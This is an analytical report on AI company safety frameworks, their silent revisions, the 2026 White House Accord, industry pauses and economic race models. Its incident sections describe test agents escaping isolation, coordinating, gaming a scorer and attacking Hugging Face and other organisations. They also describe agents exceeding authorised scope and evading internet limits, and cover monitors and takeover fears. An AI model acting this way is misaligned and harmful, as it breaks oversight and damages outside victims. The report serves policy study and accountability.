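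The researchers used 65 weighted criteria, adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyses and reduces risks, and who inside it makes and checks the decisions. For each company and criterion, they recorded a score, the passages that supported it and their reasoning.

Anthropic scored highest, with 34 per cent, and Cohere lowest, with 8 per cent. The median was 18 per cent. These scores depend heavily on the criteria, which the researchers took from a risk management proposal that some of them had helped to write. They accept that low scores may be natural in such a young field. A company that adopted the best practice of any of the twelve on every criterion would score 54 per cent. This figure is more informative, because at least one company has already made each of those commitments, so the others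 cannot easily call them impractical.

The gaps are largest in the areas that matter most for alignment. On loss of control, companies mostly describe research they might do rather than measures they will take. Most score near zero on looking for dangers nobody has yet identified. All score below 25 per cent on defining how much risk they will accept, and many rely on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" with no way of measuring them. Seven of the twelve companies score zero on internal audit.

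Most frameworks also leave the biggest decisions to the company's discretion. For instance, one says the company "may consider" a pause, without making clear who could order it. Several companies judge their own risks relative to those of competitors, so standards could fall across the industry without any company breaking its commitments. Stelling and colleagues conclude that the frameworks are more useful as internal tools than for holding companies accountable from outside. A law that only required companies to follow frameworks like these would leave that discretion in place.

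Companies can also rewrite a framework. Stelling and colleagues compared versions of the frameworks at xAI and Google DeepMind. In August 2025, xAI weakened its commitment to have outsiders test its safeguards. Google DeepMind had defined its threshold for AI that speeds up AI research as progress "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x) from 2020–2024 rates". The next version replaced those dates with "historical rates" and dropped the 2x example. DeepMind also added a provision that let it weigh a model's risk against the risks that competitors' models already posed. Stelling and colleagues warn that without a list of changes and the reasons for them, outsiders cannot easily tell whether a company has adapted its policy or weakened it.

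### Changes the companies did not announce

In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) tried to measure how much of this rewriting companies disclose. Zhu gathered the public versions of all twelve companies' frameworks and whatever each company had published about its revisions. Seven companies had at least two versions to compare. Across twelve revisions, Zhu traced 710 commitments, meaning statements in which a company binds itself to a practice, however weakly.

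Zhu checked whether the company had kept, strengthened, weakened or removed each commitment in the older text, or moved it to another document, and recorded new commitments as additions. Zhu counted a change as material if it altered what the commitment covered, what triggered it, who had to act, how firmly it bound the company, what the company would disclose, or what would follow from a test result.

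Zhu then checked whether someone who read only the company's account of the revision would learn that this commitment had changed, and in which direction. DeepMind's missing figure, for example, counts as a partly announced weakening, because the company said it had "sharpened" its definitions of dangerous capabilities. A reader would know that the definitions had changed but not that one had become less exact.

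Companies gave some account of eight of the revisions, which contained 392 material changes. They fully announced 140 of these changes, partly announced 134 and did not mention 118. Zhu's headline figure, that 64 per cent of changes were "silent", includes the partly announced changes. Those that companies did not mention make up 30 per cent. The table combines Zhu's counts for each company.

| Company | Revisions traced | Material changes | Weakened, removed or moved | Partly announced | Not mentioned |
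|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2 | 165 | 103 | 63 | 39 |
| xAI | 4 | 88 | 43 | No account published | No account published |
| Meta | 1 | 81 | 11 | 20 | 34 |
| Google DeepMind | 2 | 59 | 23 | 21 | 16 |
| OpenAI | 1 | 42 | 30 | 14 | 10 |
| Naver | 1 | 24 | 11 | 11 | 6 |
| Microsoft | 1 | 21 | 9 | 5 | 13 |

Anthropic's overall record is better than it looks from its row in the table. It published marked-up copies showing every edit for five other revisions, and no other company did this for any revision. xAI gave no account of its changes.

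Zhu also reports that 75 per cent of changes to existing commitments weakened, removed or moved them. That sounds worse than it is, because it leaves out 173 new commitments. Including them lowers the share to just under half. Counting commitments treats a trivial addition as equal to the loss of an important safeguard, so neither percentage can show whether a framework as a whole became safer.

Companies were less open about weakening a commitment than about strengthening one. They did not fully announce 70 per cent of weakenings, compared with 52 per cent of strengthenings. But the shares they never mentioned at all were similar, at 33 and 30 per cent, so companies seem to have described weakenings more vaguely rather than omitted them more often. Zhu draws no conclusion about their motives.

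One weakness of the coding is that Zhu used Claude, Anthropic's AI model, for both the first round and the checks on it, and no other person coded the documents independently. When Zhu gave a sample to two other versions of Claude, they agreed closely with the original results on which commitments had changed. They agreed less on whether a company had announced a change, falling below the usual minimum for even tentative conclusions. Using their answers would have lowered the share of silent changes in the sample from 58 per cent to 52 or 55 per cent, so the broad finding holds, but the exact rate is uncertain.

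Weakening a commitment may also improve it. In October 2024 Anthropic doubled the maximum interval between its comprehensive assessments of a model, from three months to six, saying it wanted to avoid rushed testing. On its page of policy updates, Anthropic (2026) admits that its most recent evaluations before the change had finished three days late, and says that the extra time improved them. Anthropic may have been learning from experience, escaping an inconvenient deadline, or both. An auditor could not tell which by comparing the old and new policies, and would need to check whether the later tests were better.

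None of these studies can show that companies treat legal duties more seriously than voluntary ones, as supporters of regulation might hope, because none includes a comparable group of AI developers whose commitments were legally binding throughout. Zhu comes closest by comparing revisions made before and after 1 January 2026, when California began to require large developers to publish their frameworks and justify material changes. The silent share was 60 per cent in the three revisions before that date and 67 per cent in the five after it, but eight revisions are too few to support a conclusion about the law's effect. California also requires a justification rather than a list of changes, so a company can explain why it rewrote a policy without identifying each commitment it dropped. Zhu proposes requiring companies to list every material change and its direction.

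### Anthropic drops its pledge to pause

Anthropic itself announced the most important change to any framework. It had published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, before any other leading developer had a comparable document. The policy grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels and required a stricter level for models that reached certain capabilities, such as being able to help someone make a biological weapon. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original policy's pledge to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if Anthropic built more capable models faster than it could protect them. The pledge did not depend on what competitors did.

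Anthropic had loosened the policy before. The October 2024 version replaced the general promise to pause with one to "act promptly to reduce interim risk" if the company could not immediately put the third level of safeguards in place. Its chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy could approve temporary measures that gave the same level of assurance. Zhu found no mention of this change in Anthropic's account of the revision, where the company said it was maintaining its commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards. Some firm promises remained, including one to halt the training of a sufficiently capable model until the third level of security was in place.

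In May 2025 Anthropic activated the third level for the first time. In the same month it narrowed the security standard for that level to exclude theft by sophisticated insiders. It argued that too few employees could steal a model to make much difference to the risks in question.

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed the unilateral pledge. It separates what the company will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The industry recommendations include that every developer make a strong argument that its models will not cause a catastrophe, but Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

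Anthropic still promises to delay development in two situations, both involving highly capable models, such as one that could compress two years of AI progress into one year. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that all relevant competitors can already make such an argument, it will delay until it matches their precautions. Neither promise applies when Anthropic is level with a careless competitor, which is when a pause would hurt it most.

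Anthropic's main reason is that the overall danger depends on every developer. It argues that if one company paused while others continued without strong safeguards, the least careful companies would set the pace of development, and the company that paused would lose its ability to do safety research on the leading models. Anthropic says this had not yet happened but looked likely enough to prepare for. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told *TIME* that unilateral commitments made little sense if competitors were "blazing ahead".

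Anthropic (2026) gives further reasons in its announcement of the new version. It had hoped that when a model crossed a threshold, the evidence would persuade governments and other companies to act. But it often could not tell whether a model had crossed one. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing did not show that the risk was high. Anthropic supported a large laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous, and by the time such studies finished, more powerful models were available.

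Governments had also moved more slowly than Anthropic had hoped, in what it calls an "anti-regulatory political climate". Some of the safeguards the old policy would have required at higher levels might be impossible for one company alone. RAND, a research organisation, had concluded that security against the most capable state attackers was not currently possible and would probably need help from national security agencies. Anthropic says it could have kept the old structure by defining the higher levels to be easy to meet, but that this would have defeated the policy's purpose.

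The company also claims that earlier versions of the policy had some successes. It says the policy pushed it to develop better filters against requests for help with chemical and biological weapons, that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months, and that lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union drew on the idea.

In place of the pledge, Anthropic promised to publish a roadmap of safety goals and, every three to six months, a report on the risks of its models, with outside review in some circumstances. The goals are not binding, and Anthropic grades its own progress. According to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), the company met one goal in October, almost three months early, by completing an automated system for finding ways past its safeguards. Anthropic also clarified in April that it remained free to pause whenever it saw fit.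 Eadicicco's *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (2026) reports that the company paused the general release of new advanced models in November.

Critics thought that leaving Anthropic free to pause was a poor substitute for a promise to pause. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, treats the revision as a question of trust. He accepts that the old policy produced modestly better safeguards and led competitors to write frameworks. But he says that Anthropic changed its requirements when they became inconvenient, and that it is now "basically giving up on hard commitments and barriers to releasing models". He thinks the company will instead produce arguments that it finds reasonable and decide for itself whether the benefits of a release outweigh the risks. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its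 next AI model* that by November the company faced mounting criticism from AI safety advocates it had once counted as its closest allies.

Anthropic also did not disclose everything it had changed, though it explained the loss of the pause pledge at length. Zhu counted 86 material changes in version 3.0. In its account of them, the company partly announced 31 and did not mention 27. One of the unmentioned changes removed a promise to keep a list of capabilities that might require stronger safeguards. Version 3.0 was Anthropic's largest revision, and the company published no marked-up copy.

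This episode is stronger evidence than the Superalignment pledge that voluntary promises give way under pressure. Anthropic gave way even though it had the highest-scoring framework in Stelling and colleagues' study, and it says openly that competition was one reason. It concludes that the best way to implement its recommendations is probably for third parties to govern all relevant frontier developers and judge their safety arguments. It also wants countries to harmonise any national rules.

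But part of Anthropic's explanation also counts against regulation. Its trouble with thresholds supports Thiergart's warning about standards that nobody knows how to measure. A sceptic about government could add that Anthropic was able within two and a half years to correct a policy it thought badly designed, and that legislatures are often slower. This defence is persuasive only if the revision actually corrected the policy. Outsiders have little besides Anthropic's own reasoning to judge that by, and the company had a commercial interest in the result.

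### The White House Accord of September 2026

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Every company except xAI had signed the 2023 commitments. Several of the companies had recently disclosed that their models had gained access to outside systems during tests. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, Trump called the agreement morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves.

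The signatories agreed to four layers of control:

- Internal controls to monitor what models can do and whether they are aligned, during both training and deployment, and to ensure that they do not hack into or access systems in unintended ways.
- An internal team to check that those controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
- An independent external auditor or evaluator to assess the controls.
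- An independent committee of the company's board to oversee the work and receive reports from the teams and auditors.

The Accord created no legal duties, although its text states that it may make sense to turn the measures into law later. Its main advance on the 2023 commitments is the auditor, who could examine a company's conduct from the inside, whereas Wang and colleagues had only public documents. The value of an audit depends on who does it and what they examine. Kumari, in *US AI accord*, notes that there is no common, government-appointed auditor and no single method of testing. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who will audit the auditors. She runs a firm that sells AI assessments, so she has both experience of the work and a commercial interest in the answer.

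The auditor's findings go to the company's board, and none of the four layers requires the company to publish them. A board that takes safety seriously could use them to overrule its executives. If the board did nothing, outsiders might never learn that the auditor had found a problem. The Accord therefore repeats the omission that Wang and colleagues criticised in the 2023 commitments.

The White House followed up in October, when Trump created the Super Intelligence Force, a group of senior officials who are to coordinate federal policy and report within 120 days on the risks and opportunities of AI, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). Officials also met the signatories on 3 December and agreed deadlines with them. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the companies are to form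 the internal team, hire the external auditor and announce how they will put the internal controls in place by 31 December 2026. They committed to minimum internal standards for those controls by 31 January 2027, and will "aim" to have a board committee review their compliance by then.

These deadlines make the Accord more specific than the 2023 commitments. Anyone will be able to check whether a company has announced its process on time, and a company could easily show that it has hired an auditor by naming one. It is harder for outsiders to tell whether the controls work, because the companies set their own minimum standards and choose their own assessors.

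## The incidents of 2026 and the companies' own pauses

In the spring and summer of 2026, AI models that OpenAI and Anthropic were testing broke into other organisations' computers, which neither company had intended. Both companies later halted some of their work, though no law required them to, and asked governments for rules. Their promises can therefore be compared with what they did when caution became expensive.

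### The attack on Hugging Face

In July OpenAI ran ExploitGym, a test in which each AI agent (a model that uses software tools to carry out a task over many steps) has to break into a practice program and retrieve a hidden code. To learn how capable its models were, OpenAI left out many of the safeguards that protect its customers. It intended the agents to work separately and without internet access, but they got round both restrictions.

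About 1,200 agents found one another and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, worked with Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI never planned to release. Greenblatt (2026), in a summary of the same title for Redwood, attributes roughly 5 per cent of it to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of OpenAI's main models.

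The agents were trying to cheat. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any of its models, and that those 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks the agents discussed. The agents soon worked out the hidden codes without doing the exercise. But they believed the scorer would also check how they had obtained the codes, and many attacked Hugging Face to learn how the scorer worked. There was no such check, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

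This is goal misspecification on a larger scale than the laboratory examples. OpenAI found that similar cheating had become more common during a training run that contributed to the research model, and that the training had rewarded it. Some agents noted in their written reasoning that Hugging Face was outside their task but carried on. One hesitated until another agent told it to go ahead, which it treated as permission. Others refused to take part, and a few tried to stop the transfer of private data.

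OpenAI never meant to release the model most responsible, so a law that required approval only before release would not have covered it. A rule aimed at this danger would have to cover what companies do internally.

The other is that OpenAI already used automated monitors to read the models' reasoning in many training runs and in most of its staff's work with coding agents, but not in these tests. It estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. That may be optimistic, because OpenAI has been improving the monitors with hindsight. Even so, a simple legal duty to monitor such tests might have prevented the attack. Opponents can reply that OpenAI has since adopted that duty voluntarily, and that few legislators would have thought to require it in May.

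### How long outsiders waited to hear

In late May, one of OpenAI's teams noticed agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet. When the agents' activity caused an outage in early July, the people who handled it did not understand why those messages mattered. They closed some of the gaps, and the tests resumed. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes this as a failure to act on several warnings.

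Hugging Face detected the intruder without knowing whose it was. It published what it knew on 16 July and reported the attack to law enforcement, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI's own alarm came on 19 July. Its staff linked it to the attack the next day, and the company admitted its part on 21 July. Hugging Face's chief executive said he strongly believed that OpenAI had no malicious intent.

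OpenAI was much slower to report another incident. On 18 June one of its agents gained access to a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI learned of this in August and told the Australian government on 10 September, 84 days after the access and at least ten days after learning of it. The government could not begin its own inquiries until it knew, though a company may reasonably want to establish the facts before it notifies anyone. In the Hugging Face case, the victim had already gone public when OpenAI came forward. That may help to explain why OpenAI reported it sooner, though two cases cannot prove it.

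Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had breached three organisations during tests it had set up incorrectly, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). The earliest tests took place in April, at least three months before the disclosure. Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident in September.

These reports are a selected sample and give only a minimum count of incidents, because an incident becomes public only if somebody notices it and the victim or the company reveals it. Some laws now require certain reports. A company that searches its records and publishes what it finds also looks worse than one that never searches, so a lack of similar reports from other developers is not evidence that their models are safer.

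The sample is also skewed in the other direction, because several of the cases come from cybersecurity tests, in which developers ask models to hack something and often reduce the safeguards. OpenAI later found that its research model's tendency to compromise infrastructure in ExploitGym could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the instructions and software of the commercial ChatGPT. The incidents show that such behaviour can occur, but not how often it occurs in ordinary use.

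Even the independent investigation depended on OpenAI's consent. Two METR employees and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood spent six days at the company. OpenAI chose which dates and questions they could examine, and these excluded the earlier incidents in training, the quality of its safeguards and its planned remedies. It could also remove any non-public information from their report. METR took no payment but accepted about $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models. METR says OpenAI was forthcoming, invited the team back twice and supplied more data when the team identified gaps.

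METR admits in a footnote that the risk of discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in future influenced its judgement calls in drafting and redaction, though it stands by its conclusions. An investigator with a legal right of entry would have less reason to worry about being invited back. METR has also called for independent inquiries into root causes, which The Decoder reports could take weeks or months. Investigators would examine whether particular training runs had taught a model to misbehave, and whether the developer's planned fixes would work.

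### What the companies stopped

On 18 August OpenAI announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the latest models it intended to release. Reinforcement learning is a stage of training that rewards a model for its results. OpenAI also kept its largest planned training run on hold. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gives two reasons: the Hugging Face attack, and early evidence that a forthcoming model called Astra might reach the "Critical" level of cybersecurity risk in the company's safety framework. OpenAI moved staff to security, safety and alignment, and said the work had caused significant cost and delay to its research.

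The restriction did not last long. OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026), and began releasing GPT-6 Astra to selected customers on 3 September. By then it had tightened its monitoring and isolated its tests more thoroughly, but it decided for itself that these changes were enough.

A second pause followed in September. During training, an OpenAI agent got past the limits on its internet access and reached a public chatbot, and other agents had probed government websites. OpenAI said it would pause all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, and any use of them with tools. According to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026), it also shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. Shelving a finished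 model because of its behaviour is close to what advocates of safety frameworks hoped companies would do.

It is less clear whether the September pause has ended, or how. After OpenAI's statement of 30 November, the Turkish technology site Webtekno reported in *OpenAI, "Yapay Zekâyı Yavaşlatma" Çağrısında Anthropic'e Destek Verdi* that the pause's status remained uncertain. OpenAI says the pause put it at a real competitive disadvantage, but outsiders cannot estimate that disadvantage without knowing how long the pause lasted.

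Anthropic revealed on 31 August, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), that it had halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks. By late October, before it paused general releases in November, it had also decided to delay pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pre-training is the first and most expensive stage, in which a model acquires its basic abilities. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, Dario Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay. He also said that it had freed staff to find and fix more than 18,000 security problems, and that Anthropic would extend it if it was not satisfied by January. Smaller-scale research continued, as UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development*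 (2026) notes, so Anthropic would recover some of the lost time.

The US government imposed some of the restraint of 2026. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks to comply with export controls. OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 and restrict access to parts of it after officials judged that it had similar capabilities. Both episodes came before the industry's public calls for a slowdown. They show that the government could already hold back a model, although these interventions concerned access to the models rather than their alignment.

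### What the industry asked of governments

On 28 July, a week after OpenAI admitted its part in the attack, 1,134 employees of leading AI companies published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". The signatories came from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta and included chief executives and chief scientists, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop technical and governance tools for controlling the pace of automated AI development, in which AI systems build their successors, but they did not yet ask for any slowdown.

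They reasoned that no company could slow down alone without falling behind its competitors, as Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) explains. OpenAI endorsed the letter as a company. Its statement, quoted in thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, said the world might need to pace AI "at some point in the future". Three weeks later, OpenAI announced its first pause.

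Amodei (2026) went further in September, arguing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies had to slow the growth of capabilities now. He wrote that AI had begun to speed up its own development, a process called recursive self-improvement. He also thought that a group of agents as misaligned as those that attacked Hugging Face, but more capable, could do catastrophic damage. He worried that within six to twelve months such a group might be able to take over much of the internet.

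He proposed three steps:

- Every frontier developer gives outside evaluators continuing access like an employee's, so that they can check its training and report incidents. Anthropic committed to this at once and asked governments to require it of others.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Amodei said some of this coordination would be legally difficult and would need government support.
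- Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Amodei thought earlier calls for a pause made little sense because the models of 2023 were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous behaviour. Current models are far more informative, and he believes that studying them for an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. Pausing late in development answers the objection that a pause would deprive alignment researchers of the systems they need. But MIRI would consider this the most dangerous time to rely on a pause, because a developer that misjudged how close it was to the critical level would have no time left to stop.

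OpenAI called for mandatory national regulation on 9 September, according to Reuters' *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (2026). Such rules would bind its competitors as well as itself. Its next major statement, an essay on 30 November, was less clear about the government's role. OpenAI proposed limits on how intelligent AI may become relative to people and wanted developers to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each capability threshold, according to The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4*. Webtekno points out that the essay did not mention government intervention or any mechanism to enforce the limits.

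For these thresholds, OpenAI favours perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, accepted that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and misses improvements that come from letting a model reason for longer. A legal threshold based on training computation also misses those improvements.

Anthropic's requests became stronger over the year. In June, Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* recommended that the law require regular risk reports and a published review by an independent evaluator. By the end of November, Amodei wanted federal law to let a regulator block the release of a model that proved too dangerous. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) listed five elements for such a law: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, speed limits on recursive self-improvement, and a controlled pace for the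 frontier as a whole. The assessments would take place before training and internal use, so they would have covered OpenAI's research model. Amodei also wanted states to remain free to go further in most areas, and companies to remain liable for harm even if they had followed the rules.

The speed limit would be a waiting period of 60 to 90 days in which a developer could not use a new frontier model to improve the next one. Anthropic immediately adopted a 14-day version, with exemptions for alignment, security and safety work. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers the 14-day version hopelessly inadequate. He assumes, for the sake of argument, that six generations of models would separate the start of full recursive self-improvement from a critical level of capability. Waiting 14 days for each would add twelve weeks in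 total. The waiting period that Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants in law would add 12 to 18 months, which is roughly the extra time Amodei said could greatly reduce the risk.

Amodei still calls a complete pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi wants him to say whether he would favour a pause that included every relevant country. If he would, his dispute with MIRI is mainly about what states can agree on and verify. But Amodei also cites AI's benefits and his belief that companies can build it safely, and no treaty would resolve those objections.

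Anthropic is asking for rules that would constrain it, but a company may also want rules that hurt its rivals more, a suspicion libertarians raise forcefully. Whether the rules would work does not depend on Anthropic's motives, but those motives are a reason to give its request little weight as evidence of danger, particularly because its shares had begun trading eleven days before Amodei's second essay.

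### Restraint, or damage control?

Opponents of regulation can reasonably say that companies stopped voluntarily. OpenAI paused within weeks of the attack, far faster than a legislature could have acted, and later shelved a model it had planned to sell. In February, Anthropic had withdrawn its pledge to pause, arguing that pausing alone made little sense. Yet by late October it had decided to delay its next model without waiting for its competitors to do the same, so its freedom to pause proved more valuable than critics of the February change had expected.

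Supporters can reply that OpenAI's pauses came only after its agents had intruded on outsiders. The tests continued despite signs of trouble in May and the outage in July. The companies then decided what to halt, how long to halt it and what would count as fixed. Hugging Face and the Australian government, which bore some of the risk, had no say. The new evaluators may eventually provide a check, but thezvi reports that the companies, partly to protect their intellectual property, have not given them the full employee-like access they promised.

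Nobody compelled the companies to pause, but each had reason to expect more intervention if it seemed careless, because the US government had already restricted models from both OpenAI and Anthropic by July. The pauses therefore show how companies act when a state might step in, and they might act differently if it could not.

Anthropic's delay of pre-training is the best evidence of restraint not prompted by an incident, but it is difficult to check. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* notes that Anthropic is the only source for both the original date and the new one, and that it released new versions of Fable and Mythos on 9 November. Anthropic also disclosed the delay in its share sale prospectus, filed on 26 October. The writer is scathing but believes that Anthropic moved something, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. Securities law therefore made a voluntary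 pause more credible.

A better test would look at incidents that never became public. OpenAI now expects its staff to pause an activity after a severe alert if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. Embedded evaluators could count such alerts at each company and record how often work stopped, for how long, and whether anyone outside knew of the problem at the time. Stopping as readily for hidden problems as for comparable ones that victims or journalists had exposed would be strong evidence of voluntary restraint. If companies mostly stopped after exposure, supporters of regulation would have good reason to say that publicity and the threat of intervention had caused the pauses.

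Anthropic's decision in January could provide a smaller test. If Anthropic extends the delay while a competitor moves ahead, it will have accepted a competitive disadvantage without an incident forcing it to. If it starts on time, outsiders will not know whether it met its safety goals or gave in to commercial pressure, unless it publishes those goals beforehand and lets its evaluators report whether it met them.

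## Economic models of why developers may neglect alignment

When AI companies asked for rules in 2026, they mainly argued that none of them could slow down alone without falling behind. Economists have modelled that claim and an older one, that a company takes too little care when other people would bear most of the harm. Their models can show which assumptions lead developers to neglect alignment, and which rules would change developers' choices if those assumptions hold. The probability of a disaster is an input the modeller chooses, so the models can't be used to estimate it.

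### Harm to outsiders

A developer with no competitors can still neglect alignment. Suppose, with invented numbers, that it will earn 100 from a new model unless a disaster destroys the business. More alignment work would cost 10 and lower the chance of disaster by five percentage points. That saves the developer only 5 on average, so it does not do the work. If a disaster would also cost everyone else 1,000, the same work would save them 50 on average, but the developer ignores this benefit because it is an externality, meaning it falls on others. A developer that had to pay for all the harm would do the work, but no company, insured or not, could pay for the worst disasters.

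*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) models an economy in which every industry can switch to a new technology that grows faster than the old one. The new technology may turn out to be harmful, and an industry that has switched may be unable to go back. The longer society goes without a disaster, the less reason it has to expect one, so it does best to adopt the technology gradually, starting where the damage would be smallest. Firms make the same calculation but count only the damage they would suffer themselves, so they adopt too early.

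In one illustration, the technology has a 20 per cent chance of being disastrous, and a disaster would take 20 years on average to appear. The disaster would do damage worth one to five times an industry's output, and half the industries using the technology could not give it up. Under these assumptions, the best path takes about 40 years to reach full adoption. If the technology grows by 3.8 per cent a year instead of 2.6, the best path takes almost 60 years, because a more capable technology also does more damage.

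Acemoglu and Lensman propose a tax on using the technology, equal to the expected damage that the firm would not bear. In the slower-growth case, their formula gives an initial tax of about 71 per cent of output for an industry where a disaster would do damage worth four times its output, with half the damage falling on outsiders. The tax has to differ between industries. A uniform tax delays adoption, but an industry can still adopt first because its damage falls on other people, as when disinformation harms democracy but makes money for social media platforms. If separate taxes are impractical, a temporary ban in the most dangerous industries can still improve on no regulation.

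A regulator would have to know which industries those are, and critics would raise the knowledge problem here. The model also assumes that society learns about the danger at the same rate however many industries adopt the technology. Acemoglu and Lensman accept that if people learn mainly from using it, some early adoption may be worthwhile as an experiment. Their model covers only the use of a finished technology, so it leaves out harm done during development, such as the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents during internal tests.

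### A race between two developers

Competition gives developers another reason to neglect alignment. In an invented example, two developers compete for a prize worth 100, which a disaster would destroy for both. If both take care, the risk of disaster is 5 per cent and each has an even chance of winning, so each expects half of 95, or 47.5. If only one hurries, the risk rises to 20 per cent, but that developer has an 80 per cent chance of winning, so it expects 64 and the other expects 16. If both hurry, the risk is 35 per cent and each expects 32.5.

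| | B takes care | B hurries |
|---|---|---|
| **A takes care** | A 47.5, B 47.5 (risk 5%) | A 16, B 64 (risk 20%) |
| **A hurries** | A 64, B 16 (risk 20%) | A 32.5, B 32.5 (risk 35%) |

Each developer does better by hurrying, whatever the other does. If the other is careful, hurrying raises its expected payoff from 47.5 to 64, and if the other hurries, from 16 to 32.5. Both therefore hurry and expect 32.5 each, although they would expect 47.5 each if both were careful. Both know the danger, but a developer that slows down alone reduces its own expected payoff to 16.

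A fine can reverse this incentive. Hurrying gains a developer 16.5 in either case, so a developer certain to be fined more than that would take care instead. If the law covers both developers, both take care, so neither pays the fine and each expects 15 more than without the law. A company could therefore sincerely want a rule that restricts it, provided the rule also restricts its rival.

The fine has to be larger if the regulator might miss the offence. If it catches half of the developers that hurry, the fine must exceed 33. If it catches one in ten, the fine must exceed 165, which is more than the whole prize and perhaps more than the company could pay. If fines were limited to 100, the regulator would have to catch about one in six. A disaster might also prevent the state from collecting the fine. When both developers hurry, the chance of this is 35 per cent, so the fine would have to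 exceed 25.4 even if a developer were certain to be caught.

Now suppose that developer B is in another country, where the law does not apply, so B still hurries. The fine still makes A take care, which lowers the risk of disaster from 35 to 20 per cent, but A's expected earnings fall from 32.5 to 16 while B's rise to 64. A government that cared only about A's earnings would not pass the law. One that also counted harm to its own people would pass it if a disaster would cost them more than 110, because the law lowers the risk by 15 percentage points and costs A 16.5. This calculation leaves out any harm from B's victory, which may be what the government fears most. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) notes that regulation can sometimes control a race to the bottom, but that this is difficult beyond a country's borders.

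The example also depends on how much a developer gains by hurrying. If hurrying alone gave it less than about a 59 per cent chance of winning, it would do better to take care even without a fine.

### What makes a race more dangerous

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between AI teams in which each team chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works instead of causing a disaster.

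The result depends on the number of teams, *n*, the range over which their capability varies, *μ*, and the enmity between them, *e*. When *μ* is high, skill matters more than cutting corners. When *e* is 0, a team does not mind who wins, and when *e* is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose no team knows its own capability or any other team's. A team that cuts its safety level slightly becomes more likely to win, but also more likely to cause a disaster if it wins. These effects balance when each team's safety level equals *μ*/(*en*), up to a maximum of 1. With *μ* at 1 and full enmity, two teams each choose a safety level of 0.5, so the chance of disaster is 50 per cent. With five teams, it is 80 per cent. Halving the enmity between two teams makes both choose complete safety.

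Armstrong and colleagues therefore suggest building trust between teams, merging them, and steering research towards methods where skimping on safety gives little advantage. In their model, fewer teams are usually safer, but more teams can be safer if each knows only its own capability and capability matters a great deal. Only weak teams then skimp on safety, and a weak team is less likely to win against many rivals.

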